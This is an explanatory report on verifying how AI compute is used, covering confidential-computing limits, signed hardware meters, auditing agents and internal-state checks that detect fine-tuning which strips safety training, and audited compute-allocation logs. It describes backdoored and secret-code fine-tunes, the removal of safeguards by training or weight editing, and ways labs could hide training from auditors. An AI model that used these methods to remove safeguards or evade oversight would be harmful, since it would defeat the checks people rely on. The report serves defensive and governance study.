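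Tan and colleagues report no enforcement results. They plan to measure how many steps of known attacks trigger a rule, how long the checks take and how often the gate stops harmless files. In their one worked example, which is hypothetical, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run hidden code, and the gate quarantines it.

The proposed signatures come from software tools, not from a key in a chip. They can show who made a claim and that nobody has changed it since, but a developer could still sign a false description of its own training. To prevent that, an attested training program would have to do the signing, as in the fine-tuning example.

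### What confidential mode hides from the operator

Chip makers designed confidential computing to protect tenants from others, including the operator. A hospital can use it to process patient records on a rented machine without letting the cloud company read them. Normally, the tenant verifies the operator's machine before sending it any data. An operator trying to identify training instead needs evidence from the tenant, who decides whether to provide it.

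Confidential mode also takes away some of the evidence that an operator might otherwise collect for itself.

| Evidence | What the operator can see in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Chips and hours on the bill | No change |
| Detailed GPU performance counters | Switched off in full confidential mode |
| Remote-management readings from the GPU | Anonymous information about the card's health |
| Readings through NVIDIA's driver | Only what the tenant's virtual machine reports |
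| Performance counters on the CPU | Restricted on Intel, available on AMD |
| Data moving between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, though the amount and timing may remain visible |
| Power measured outside the server | No change |

The GPU entries come from Nertney and Mandakolathur, who explain that NVIDIA switches off the performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. A workload classifier makes the same inference. A developer mode turns the counters back on, but NVIDIA notes that attestation then fails, so a tenant cannot use this mode to give an operator both detailed counters and a valid attestation.

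The nine counters in Rahman and Tajdari's classifier are less detailed, and NVIDIA's white paper does not list which of them remain available. The operator would have trouble reading them in any case, because confidential mode assigns the whole GPU to the tenant's virtual machine, and only the driver inside that machine can use it. Ordinary rentals that assign GPUs this way present the same problem. Power draw and temperature might count as information about the card's health, but the white paper does not define the term.

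CPU makers have handled the same conflict differently. According to *TEEcorrelate*, by Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues, Intel restricts the operator's access to performance counters, which makes unusual activity harder to detect. AMD leaves the counters available, and an attacker can use them to learn about the protected work. The paper proposes a defence that would keep the counters useful while protecting the tenant's secrets.

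The operator may still be able to infer something about a training job from the data moving between the CPU and GPU. In the common setup, encrypted data passes through memory that the operator's software can also reach, so the operator could in principle measure how much moves and when. A tenant could disguise that pattern, and newer hardware can bypass the shared memory.

An operator could resolve much of this conflict through its rental terms, for example by requiring tenants above a certain size to run a reviewed monitoring program and share its attestation. For declared fine-tuning, that could give the operator better evidence than counters while revealing less of the tenant's data. If the tenant refuses, the operator has only account records and outside measurements, which makes confidential mode useful to somebody hiding a training run. Most tenants would have legitimate reasons for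 using this mode, so an operator could not reasonably treat the choice as suspicious.

### Physical access

Attackers with physical access to a machine have defeated some of these protections. In its white paper, NVIDIA promises protection against "basic physical attacks", such as using a device to read data on the connection between the CPU and GPU, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks".

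Attacks on the machines matter most when a government checks a lab that has its own data centre, because the lab has plenty of time to carry them out. With a stolen signing key, the lab could make a false record look genuine. The AViD summary concludes that attestations from inside a data centre controlled by a hostile state are probably not enough on their own, and that outside measurements could be harder to manipulate. A verifier could compare each signed record with readings from a power meter to check that the machines were busy when the record shows them training.

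### Signed meters and new hardware

Chips could also sign measurements of their own activity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes meters that count clock cycles or other signs of computation, ideally inside a trusted execution environment. The chip would sign the readings with its own key, so a regulator could check that they came from that chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* notes that NVIDIA's confidential mode provides basic protection for telemetry but does not guarantee a full account of the GPU's use.

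O'Gara and colleagues propose using signed evidence to account for compute use, classify workloads (including telling pretraining from later stages), and check facts about the model or dataset, such as whether the developer used a particular collection of data. They report no accuracy figures for any of these uses. Signed readings would prevent an operator from inventing telemetry, but a developer could still disguise a run or split it up.

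Checking the dataset becomes harder when a run uses many chips. Developers often give each group of chips different layers of the model, so only the first group receives the text and the others receive intermediate numbers. A verifier then can't confirm from any single chip which data trained the whole model. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open question, along with how to use trusted execution environments across many GPUs and servers.

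*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the system would erase its secrets, including the signing key. The design would be open for rival states to inspect.

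The second processor would attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result, recording which data and how much computation were used to produce it. If three groups of chips contributed 4 × 10²⁴, 3 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model, the processors could add these up and issue a statement that the model used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, without revealing the exact total of 9 × 10²⁴. Receipts could also record the training method, including whether the developer used reinforcement learning.

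The same receipts could help show that no undeclared training took place. In the fine-tuning example, the operator would need receipts for all 192 GPU-hours in the day, including idle time, not just for the two hours of declared training. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might hide computation in the inputs, for instance by presenting another model's output as ordinary training data, but they think this problem is probably solvable.

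The hardware could not detect a developer's intentions. Petrie and colleagues expect it to govern only the most compute-intensive AI, because some people will always have access to other chips. Someone removing the safety training from a downloaded model could use those chips. The design would be more useful for an agreement between states about frontier training, which needs too many chips to move easily to unmonitored hardware.

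Neither proposal is ready for use. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was technically feasible, but warned that strong physical security and the verification software could take several years to develop. They suggest that early versions could use existing confidential-computing features, with a modified network card as the second processor and locks, seals and cameras to protect the server. O'Gara and colleagues give no delivery date and call for more research on tampering, privacy, cost and the time needed for large-scale deployment. A year later, the AViD summary still listed evidence about training, such as the amount of computation used, as a direction for future research.

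*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes Lucid Computing's plan for a smaller test on existing hardware. The company would equip two servers, each with eight H100s, to provide evidence of where the work runs, which model is loaded and whether the chips' readings match a declared list of jobs. Independent testers would try to defeat the system, and the results would be published even if they were unfavourable. The testers might examine the claim that a cluster ran only inference during a given period. That would test whether any training took place, but not whether a verifier can tell one kind of training from another.

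## Detecting fine-tuning that removes safety training

Suppose two tenants use LoRA to fine-tune the same 70-billion-parameter model, with the same settings and ten million tokens of text each. One trains it on customer-service transcripts and the other on examples that teach it to answer harmful requests. Both runs take about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, multiply matrices of the same sizes in the same order, store the same amount of optimiser data and send the same volume of gradients between chips. The text changes the numbers in the matrices but has almost no effect on which operations the chips perform.

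An operator therefore can't expect to separate the two runs by power, temperature, timing or network traffic, however good its sensors are. Rahman and Tajdari call their GPU readings "content-agnostic" and treat this as a privacy advantage, but it also means the readings reveal little about what a model is learning. Neither their classifier nor Gargiulo and Kulp's distinguishes one kind of training from another. No published study appears to have tested whether physical signals can distinguish a harmful fine-tune from a harmless one, so this conclusion is inferred from how the hardware works.

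### What could still differ

The two runs would differ physically because a chip's power draw depends partly on the numbers it processes. According to *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), the energy depends more on how much the values change between adjacent rows or columns of a matrix than on the values themselves. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) summarises two experiments. In one, an A100 drew 67% more power and ran about 4% slower when it multiplied matrices of random values instead of fixed ones. In the other, changing the values altered power by almost 40%, while the average running time stayed the same to within microseconds.

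Those experiments compared artificial extremes. In a language model, harmful and harmless text both pass through the same weights and become long lists of irregular numbers, so the difference in power would probably be far smaller. It could easily be too small to distinguish from the 2–3% differences Kimpson and colleagues found between A100s of the same type.

The length of the examples could also differ. Two datasets with the same total number of tokens may divide them into many short texts or a few long ones, which changes the amount of computation needed to compare tokens within each text. But short and long examples are both common in legitimate fine-tuning, so this difference would reveal the format of the data and not its purpose.

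Mixture-of-experts models are the most plausible exception, because the text determines which experts process each token. *RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this routing to detect harmful prompts during inference. It counted the GPU threads working for each expert while a model read a prompt, then calculated each expert's share of the work in its layer. A linear classifier turned these shares into a risk score.

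Lv and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across four open models, the AUROC was above 0.91 for types of harm that the classifier had not been fitted to. In a preliminary test, they paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same structure that differed mainly in a few words, and the readings still contained a usable signal.

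This shows that hardware readings can carry some information about content, but the method would be hard to apply to fine-tuning. A training step usually combines many examples, which would blur the pattern of any one of them. The auditor would also need detailed readings from software on the machine, which a provider of bare machines does not control. A dataset that teaches a model to refuse contains many of the same harmful requests as one that teaches it to comply. The two differ mainly in the answers, so a detector that responded to the requests could also flag safety training.

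### Three kinds of operator

An operator is much more likely to detect fine-tuning that removes safety training if it can read the training data or test the finished model. Whether it can do either depends on the service it sells.

| | Company tuning its own closed model | Managed service for open-weight models | Provider of bare machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Readable | Readable | Normally off limits |
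| Original model | Known | Known, unless the customer brought its own | Unknown |
| Tuned model | Can test it before release | Can test it while it is on the service | Normally off limits |
| Response to an alarm | Refuse to deploy the model | Suspend the account, but cannot recall downloaded weights | Ask the tenant to explain |

OpenAI keeps the weights of the models it fine-tunes for customers and, according to its *Safety checks* page, runs safety checks on all of them. According to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, OpenAI tests each model after tuning in 13 categories, including illicit advice, violence and self-harm instructions. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks deployment if too many answers fail.

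Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, also screens the data before training. According to its documentation from March 2025, a job fails if the automatic screen finds harmful content above a set severity. If the data passes, Microsoft tests the tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

These checks sometimes stop legitimate customers. In a forum post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer who was training a model to plan data analysis reported that a dataset that had previously passed now failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. Another customer, in *Fine-tuning blocked*, complained that OpenAI had rejected a dataset with no disallowed content. Neither post shows how often this happens, and the services' documentation cited here includes no false-positive rates.

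OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 are due to shut down with the original model on 14 January. Customers who want to customise a model may turn to open-weight ones, where operators have less control over the result.

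Thinking Machines Lab runs Tinker, one service for those models. The company's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) give it the right, "but not the obligation", to monitor customers' use and content by automated or manual review. It can suspend accounts that break its rules, which prohibit harmful use in general but have no specific clause on removing a model's safeguards. Customers can also download the weights of certain open models, including their own modified versions, and the company would not see any further training they do elsewhere.

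The company has a stricter rule for models it develops itself. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), dated 15 July, bars users from trying to circumvent, disable or remove a model's built-in measures. The wording seems to tie this ban to producing prohibited content, so it may allow some research. The rule applies wherever someone uses the weights, but the company can do little to check compliance outside its own service. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the full weights are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and that organisations can fine-tune open-weight models and run them on infrastructure they control.

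A provider of bare machines could detect a safety-removal run only by its size, and the earlier estimate of three GPU-hours for such a run may be too high. A January 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) described an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples overrode many of the safeguards in two models. The fine-tuning cost $0.20 on OpenAI's service.

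### Auditing agents

Screening training examples one at a time has known limits, because a dataset can weaken safeguards even when no single example looks harmful. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, therefore gave an AI agent the whole job to investigate. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, had access to the training dataset, the original model and the tuned model. It could use six tools, in any order:

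- read individual training examples
- get a summary of the whole dataset, which other AI models produced by reading it in sections
- put the same question to both models and compare the answers
- run Python code
- run a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests
- adapt that benchmark to whatever attack it suspected

After about 20 turns, the agent gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The operator can then choose a threshold and treat any job at or above it as adversarial.

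The adapted benchmark matters because some tuned models behave normally until a user prompts them in a particular way. In one audit, the agent worked out a secret code from three training examples and asked both models a harmful question in that code. The original model could not interpret the question, but the tuned one gave a harmful answer that a standard safety test would not have revealed.

Egler and colleagues tested eight published attacks, including training tied to special instructions, secret codes, a small amount of harmful data in a large harmless set, hidden triggers, narrow bad behaviour that spreads to other subjects, and traits passed on through a misaligned model's outputs. All eight fine-tuned models had got past the defences then in place on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. For comparison, the agent also audited five benign fine-tunes, including ones on general instructions,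 protein data and the Kashmiri language.

They audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, giving 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones. The table shows how often the agent flagged adversarial models at three false-positive rates.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
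| Training examples only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training examples and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training examples, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus dataset summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus dataset summary and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the auditing agent had a 56.2% detection rate and caught each attack in at least some audits. It did worst on attacks that passed on traits from a misaligned model, where the data contained almost no sign of the attack.

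The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it corresponds to one false alarm in 100 audits of only five benign models. Even if the audits were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. The results at the 1% rate also depend heavily on a few high scores. In the last two rows, removing the Python tool lowered detection from 56.2% to 4.2% at the 1% rate but made almost no difference at the 5% rate. The figures at 5% are probably a better guide to which tools help.

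Combining several audits seems to make the method more reliable. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits using only the training examples and questions, then had another agent review the reports and investigate further if necessary. The detection rate with no false positives rose from 5.6% to 49.4%. The operator would have to pay for at least ten audits per job, though it could reserve them for customers with access to the most capable models.

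Suppose a service receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which ten are adversarial. At the headline rates, the agent would flag five or six of the ten, along with about 100 others. A small team could review that many cases, so the agent would be useful as a first filter. It would be much less suitable for blocking jobs automatically, because only about one alarm in 19 would be correct.

Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent with misleading training data and failed, but they expect a skilled attacker might succeed. Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, so a newer model might be a better auditor. When they compared models from that period, Sonnet detected 20.3% of attacks at the 1% rate using only training examples and questions, while OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6%.

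### Harmless data and legitimate research

Some of the agent's false alarms were arguably correct. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions, can also weaken a model's safeguards. Egler and colleagues labelled these jobs benign because nobody intended harm, but the agent tested how the models behaved.

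Fine-tuning can severely weaken a model's safety training by accident. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), models that had complied with none of a benchmark's harmful requests complied with more than 52% of them after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. These were the examples that conflicted least with the models' safety training, and randomly chosen ones did more damage. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two seven-billion-parameter models also became less safe after fine-tuning on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or code.

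A job like this needs very little compute. If each of 100 examples contained 500 tokens, one pass through them with a seven-billion-parameter model would take about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or five seconds on one H100 at 40% utilisation. Several passes would still take less than a minute. A screen of the training data would find nothing harmful.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations researchers have proposed for why fine-tuning can remove safety training. Safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, or depend on a small share of the weights, so a slight change is enough to disrupt it. Fine-tuning may also pull a model back towards what it learned in pretraining, which used far more data than safety training did. The choice of examples matters too, as *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes, so two harmless datasets of the same size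 can have quite different effects.

An operator therefore has to decide whether its rule concerns the customer's purpose or the model's behaviour. A rule about behaviour would cover accidental damage, which a rule about purpose would miss, but a violation would reveal little about whether the customer was to blame. The simplest solution is to test every finished model, withhold any that fail, and investigate the customer only if the dataset or account gives further reason to. Some services could also mix safety examples into the training data, which Egler and colleagues list as an existing defence.

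Legitimate safety researchers pose the opposite problem, because they sometimes remove safeguards on purpose. Egler and colleagues had to create eight adversarial models to test their auditor. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for research on topics including safeguards that survive adversarial fine-tuning. It also suggests using such fine-tuning to test whether a model lacks a dangerous capability or hides it.

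A perfect detector would correctly flag research that involves removing a model's safety training. The operator would need to know in advance who was doing the work and how they would protect the resulting weights. It could then approve particular accounts or projects, but a dishonest customer might also claim to be doing research.

### CANARY: comparing internal states

An auditing agent has to find a question that brings out the harmful behaviour. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) instead looks for changes inside the model, even when its answers still seem normal. The method needs the weights of both the original and the tuned model, but not the training data.

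1. The auditor chooses 10 to 30 prompts on the subject of the fine-tuning and runs each one through both models.
2. At one of the middle layers, the software records the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text at that point. It subtracts the original model's hidden state from the tuned model's to get a difference, Δh.
3. A sparse autoencoder, a small network fitted to the original model, breaks Δh into separate features. The software removes the features that mostly reflect style and formatting, then rebuilds the difference from the rest.
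4. The score for each prompt is the squared length of this filtered difference, S = ‖Δĥ‖². The auditor flags the model if its average score is more than two standard deviations above the average for clean fine-tunes.

Parekh tested this by mixing harmful medical advice into otherwise harmless medical data.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters, 1–20% harmful data | 1.000 |
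| The same model with rank-4 LoRA, 2–15% harmful data | 0.82–0.86 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters, 5% harmful data | About 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 with a harmless legal persona or random tokens | About 0.5 |

On the Qwen model, CANARY's score separated clean from contaminated fine-tunes even when only 1% of the data was harmful, while a method that looked for harmful answers found nothing until the share reached 7.5%. At the two-standard-deviation threshold, CANARY flagged all the models with 1% harmful data, with an expected false-positive rate below 2.5%. The low scores for the legal persona and random tokens suggest that the score does not rise with just any change in the data.

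Parekh's detailed results do not support the abstract's claim of perfect separation at 1% contamination across four model architectures. Parekh describes results for the full range of contamination rates only for the Qwen model. At 5% contamination, three of the four architectures reached an AUROC of at least 0.95. SmolLM2 did not, because its clean fine-tunes varied much more, which made contaminated ones harder to pick out.

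LoRA is a more serious weakness for CANARY, because it is a cheap and popular way to fine-tune a model. Parekh argues that LoRA's small weight changes also limit how much lasting harm an attacker can introduce, but does not report how harmful the LoRA models were. Without that evidence, an operator should not assume that the runs CANARY misses are harmless.

It is also unclear what the score measures. Increasing the share of harmful data from 1% to 20% widened the gap between clean and contaminated models only from 3.28 to 3.67 standard deviations. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share assumes that the gap grows in proportion to the amount of harmful data. These results do not fit that assumption, so the predicted limit of 0.3% for the Qwen model is doubtful.

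The evidence on fine-tuning that removes safety training is indirect, because all the harmful data was medical advice and Parekh did not test models that had lost their refusals through harmless fine-tuning. The largest model tested had two billion parameters, and Parekh calls tests on models with 70 billion or more parameters the most important open problem. An operator would also need models fine-tuned on clean data for comparison, and these could be difficult to obtain for a service whose customers work on hundreds of subjects.

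CANARY could still be a useful second check for a managed service, which already holds both sets of weights. It might also help repair a model. Parekh suppressed 16 of the features CANARY had identified, which reduced one contaminated model's rate of harmful answers from 70% to 10% without making its text less fluent.

### Changing a model without training it

The software made that repair without any training. It blocked certain features while the model was running, and the model's behaviour changed immediately. Somebody could use a similar method to weaken safeguards, or could edit the stored weights directly.

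Such changes need no backward pass or optimiser update, so a training detector would have nothing to find, and there would be no training run to replay or attest. An operator could correctly conclude that no hidden training had taken place even while a tenant was serving a model without safeguards.

A hash check would reveal an edit to the stored weights, but not whether the edit was harmful. If the change happens only while the model runs, the hash will still match, so the operator would have to know what software was running or test the model's answers.

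An edit that only stops a model from refusing should be the easiest to detect by testing, because the model then openly complies with harmful requests. The standard benchmark did badly in Egler and colleagues' experiment partly because many attacks stayed hidden unless the user knew how to trigger them. Parekh did not test CANARY on edited models, although its comparison of hidden states does not in principle depend on how the weights changed.

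### The privacy cost of looking inside

Fine-tuning data can include patient records, private messages or a company's trade secrets, and the tuned model may reproduce parts of them. Thinking Machines Lab promises to treat confidential datasets as confidential information and not to use customers' content to train or improve its own technology. But it has the right to review content manually, so its staff may read the data.

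Automated review reduces the number of people who see the data, but it can expose the data to another company. Egler and colleagues used Anthropic's model to audit fine-tuning jobs on OpenAI's service, so Anthropic's model processed the training examples. A service could avoid sharing the data by running the auditing agent on its own machines. It would still need rules on how long to keep the agent's notes, which might quote the customer's examples.

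The auditing results roughly measure how much detection an operator loses by not reading the training data. At the 1% false-positive rate, the standard benchmark alone detected 19.4% of attacks. With the training examples, questions to both models and an adapted benchmark, auditing detected 47.7%. An operator that tests only finished models would therefore miss more than half of the attacks it could otherwise detect, at least for attacks designed to stay hidden.

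A reasonable compromise would be to test every finished model and read the dataset only when the customer has access to an especially capable model or the test raises concern. For less capable models, this would still miss attacks that pass the test. CANARY might catch some of those without anyone reading the dataset, if it works on larger models and with LoRA.

Hardware readings can also expose private data. In RouteScan, the regulator receives only summaries of each expert's workload. Lv and colleagues could not reliably recover full prompts from these summaries, but they could infer some general attributes of the text. Two studies that Gargiulo and Kulp cite reconstructed users' text from the activity of the experts. Readings detailed enough to identify harmful fine-tuning might therefore reveal some of the data the operator was trying not to read.

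The trade-off is hardest for providers that rent out bare machines. To apply any of these checks, they would have to require tenants to hand over their data or models, or to run an auditor inside the rented machine. If a tenant handed over a dataset, a signed hash from an attested run could confirm that the run used it. But these requirements would burden every tenant, and someone removing safety training could avoid them because the run is small enough to move to private hardware.

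## Company compute logs and outside audits

A lab with its own data centre knows much more about its workloads than a company that rents out bare machines knows about its customers'. The lab's staff can read the code and data of every job, so they know which jobs are pretraining, which are fine-tuning and what each one is for. An overseer has to get that information from the lab and check that it is true.

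Interest in such checks grew in 2026 with calls to "pace" AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*How to pace the US frontier*, 2026) use the term to mean moderating when developers build AI above a chosen level of capability. They wrote a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on the tools needed for pacing.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposed "verified compute allocation disclosures". Each company would log everything its chips do and regularly publish how it divides its computing power, and an outside auditor would check these disclosures. Readers could then see whether a company that promised to slow down had moved chips away from making AI more capable.

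### What the log would record

Each entry would give a workload's GPU-hours, the type of GPU and the time window. The other fields depend on the type of workload.

| Workload | Who ran it | What it used | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | Owner | Code and datasets | Links to jobs and AI agents it started, and to the agent that started it |
| External inference | Customer's API key or login | Model, tokens and transcript | Whether it feeds into training |
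| Internal inference | API key | Model, tokens and transcript | Links to AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, tokens and transcript | Link to the workload it monitors |

An API key is a code that identifies an account. The log would omit transcripts for customers with "zero data retention", an agreement that the company will not keep their prompts and answers.

One of Dean and Larsen's example log entries is an R&D job that used 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, with a training script and a web dataset. If the log was truthful, an auditor who opened those files could see whether the weights started out random, whether the job used LoRA and what the examples trained the model to do. The auditor could therefore tell whether the job was a safety-removal run, which no power or telemetry reading could reveal.

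The links between entries matter because AI agents can launch experiments themselves. An agent might use only a few GPU-hours of inference to start a training job that takes thousands. The links let an auditor trace the inference and the training job to the same project.

The log would also track reinforcement learning better than a sensor can because the company, unlike an outside observer, knows which of a model's answers it will train on. Dean and Larsen classify the answers generated during reinforcement learning as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents.

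### From GPU-hours to a published split

The company would first convert its GPU-hours to a common unit, such as H100-hours. The conversion ratio can noticeably change the share of computing power attributed to each kind of work. Suppose a company has 60,000 chips that each count as one H100, and does all its capabilities research on 40,000 newer chips. If each newer chip counts as two H100s, that research takes 57% of the company's computing power. If each counts as 2.5, the share is 63%. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

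The company would then use AI models and human reviewers to sort the workloads into capabilities work and other work. It would also estimate how much capacity was idle, including spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of the resulting compute split, alongside a second in which the company has moved most of its capabilities research compute to other uses.

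| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer inference that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer inference | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company's totals for capabilities, 66% before the change and 20% after it, include customer inference that feeds into training. The blog's caption describes the 2% as part of the 19%, but the figures add up to 100% only if the two are separate. The 1% in the second column is the 20% total minus the 19% for capabilities R&D.

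Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a split like this every two weeks. Each report would also explain the method, list discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, estimate the error rate and describe about 30 non-capabilities projects. The company would choose those projects at random, with larger ones more likely to appear.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their figures through a channel where they can be punished for false statements. They would start with the safety frameworks that large developers publish under California's SB 53, and later move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. An executive could still lie, and staff could conspire without the leadership's knowledge. But Dean and Larsen expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully if they are liable for them.

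A cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research would not stop that research from growing. In the first split, a company with 100,000 chips uses 66,000 of them for capabilities. Under a 15% cap it could use only 15,000, but once it owned 440,000 chips it could use 66,000 again. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They say that this estimate is rough and that the delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

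### The 6% error estimate

Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to get around it. They estimate that a proposed system with additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure. They also caution that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

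The estimate depends on the auditor catching both work that is missing from the log and work that the company has miscategorized. Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about companies using outside computing power and labelling capabilities work as something else. Staff under a cap could do either without deliberately lying, by interpreting the rules in their favour. Dean and Larsen would therefore require each company to state explicitly that it was doing neither.

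If the 6% is a share of all the company's computing power, it is small enough that one could still tell whether a large reallocation took place. For a company that claimed to have cut its capabilities share from 66% to 15%, the true share would be at most 21%. But 21% is still two-fifths above a 15% cap.

An error of that size could also hide a large training run. For a company with 100,000 H100s, 6% is 6,000 chips, which could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. That is nearly twice the EU's threshold. The disclosures would be much more useful for showing how a company divides its resources than for ruling out one forbidden run.

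### Making old entries hard to change

An auditor who arrives months later needs to know that nobody has rewritten the log. A company can make changes detectable with an append-only hash chain, which Liu and Sharma also used for their training records:

1. The software hashes each new entry together with the hash of the previous one: hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).
2. At regular intervals, say every hour, the company sends the latest hash to the auditor or publishes it.
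3. The auditor later recomputes the chain from the entries and compares the results with the hashes it received.

The company could change an old entry and recompute every hash after it, but it could not change the copies the auditor already holds. Publishing the hashes also stops the company from showing different logs to different auditors.

A busy AI service might produce a billion log entries, and an auditor would not want to read them all to check one. The company can instead combine the entries' hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. It can then prove that any one entry belongs to the log by supplying about 30 other hashes, roughly one kilobyte of data, without showing the auditor the other entries.

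None of this ensures that the log is accurate or complete. If an employee records a pretraining run as a safety evaluation, the chain preserves the false description, and it shows no gap if nobody records the run. But the company does have to choose its false account at the time, before it knows what an auditor will ask or what other evidence will turn up.

The company would also have to be able to delete personal data, such as a customer's transcript. It could store the transcript outside the log and record only a hash of the transcript and a random number together, so that nobody could identify a short text by guessing. It could then delete the transcript and the random number without breaking the chain.

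### Checking the log against the machines

The simplest outside check is to compare the log with the number of chips. A company with 100,000 H100s has 33.6 million chip-hours to account for every two weeks. If its entries, including idle time, add up to only 30 million, the missing 3.6 million would be enough for about 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The verifier keeps checking entries until too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

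This only works if the inventory is complete. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. To find undeclared chips, they would follow sales through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. They also warn that someone might train a large model across several sites with around 5,000 chips each, so a treaty may have to cover fairly small facilities.

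Idle time would be an obvious place to hide work. If 7% of its capacity were idle, the company above would report 2.35 million idle chip-hours every two weeks. If the chips were secretly training during those hours, they could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in six weeks. A power meter could help detect this because a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one. However, the earlier measurements show that power alone puts only a loose limit on hidden work in busy chips.

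Baker and colleagues combine power or similar readings with re-running part of the declared work. The readings help check that the declared jobs add up to the site's total activity, and re-running tests whether those jobs produce the results the company claims. Re-running is the same in principle as replaying segments of a training run.

A company could hide compute from a simple version of the re-running test by exaggerating how long real jobs took. Suppose it logs a genuine safety experiment as 10,000 GPU-hours when the work needs only 2,000. The auditor re-runs the recorded code and data and gets the right result, but the company has hidden 8,000 GPU-hours. To catch this, the auditor has to know how efficiently the job could have run. Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's best achievable utilisation as an open research problem, along with detecting code and data designed to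 fool this kind of check.

Re-running would also be expensive. An auditor repeating 1% of the work of 100,000 H100s would need about 1,000 H100s running continuously. The machines would have to be in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the company's code or models, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Audited entries could make the physical checks more accurate too. Scher and Thiergart think classifying a state's workloads would be more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. The inspectors would then have correctly labelled examples from the same machines. A verifier could fit a classifier to these examples and use it to look for unusual entries in the rest of the log.

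Whistleblower programmes may be the quickest check to put in place. Many engineers would know about a large training run, so a false log would require some of them to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues consider these programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but the programmes' success would depend on how many people were involved in the deception and how loyal they were. By contrast, Baker and colleagues expect companies or states to be able to get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

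A company could easily leave a short safety-removal run out of its logs, because the run is too small to show up in an inventory or on a power meter. If the company did log the run, automated screening of the run's code and dataset could find it, as it could on a managed fine-tuning service.

### What counts as capabilities research

Auditors can find out how many hours a job took by checking the machines, but they can't determine this way whether the job was for capabilities research. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer. Their main examples are training more capable models, running experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering data, and running internal inference that supports any of these.

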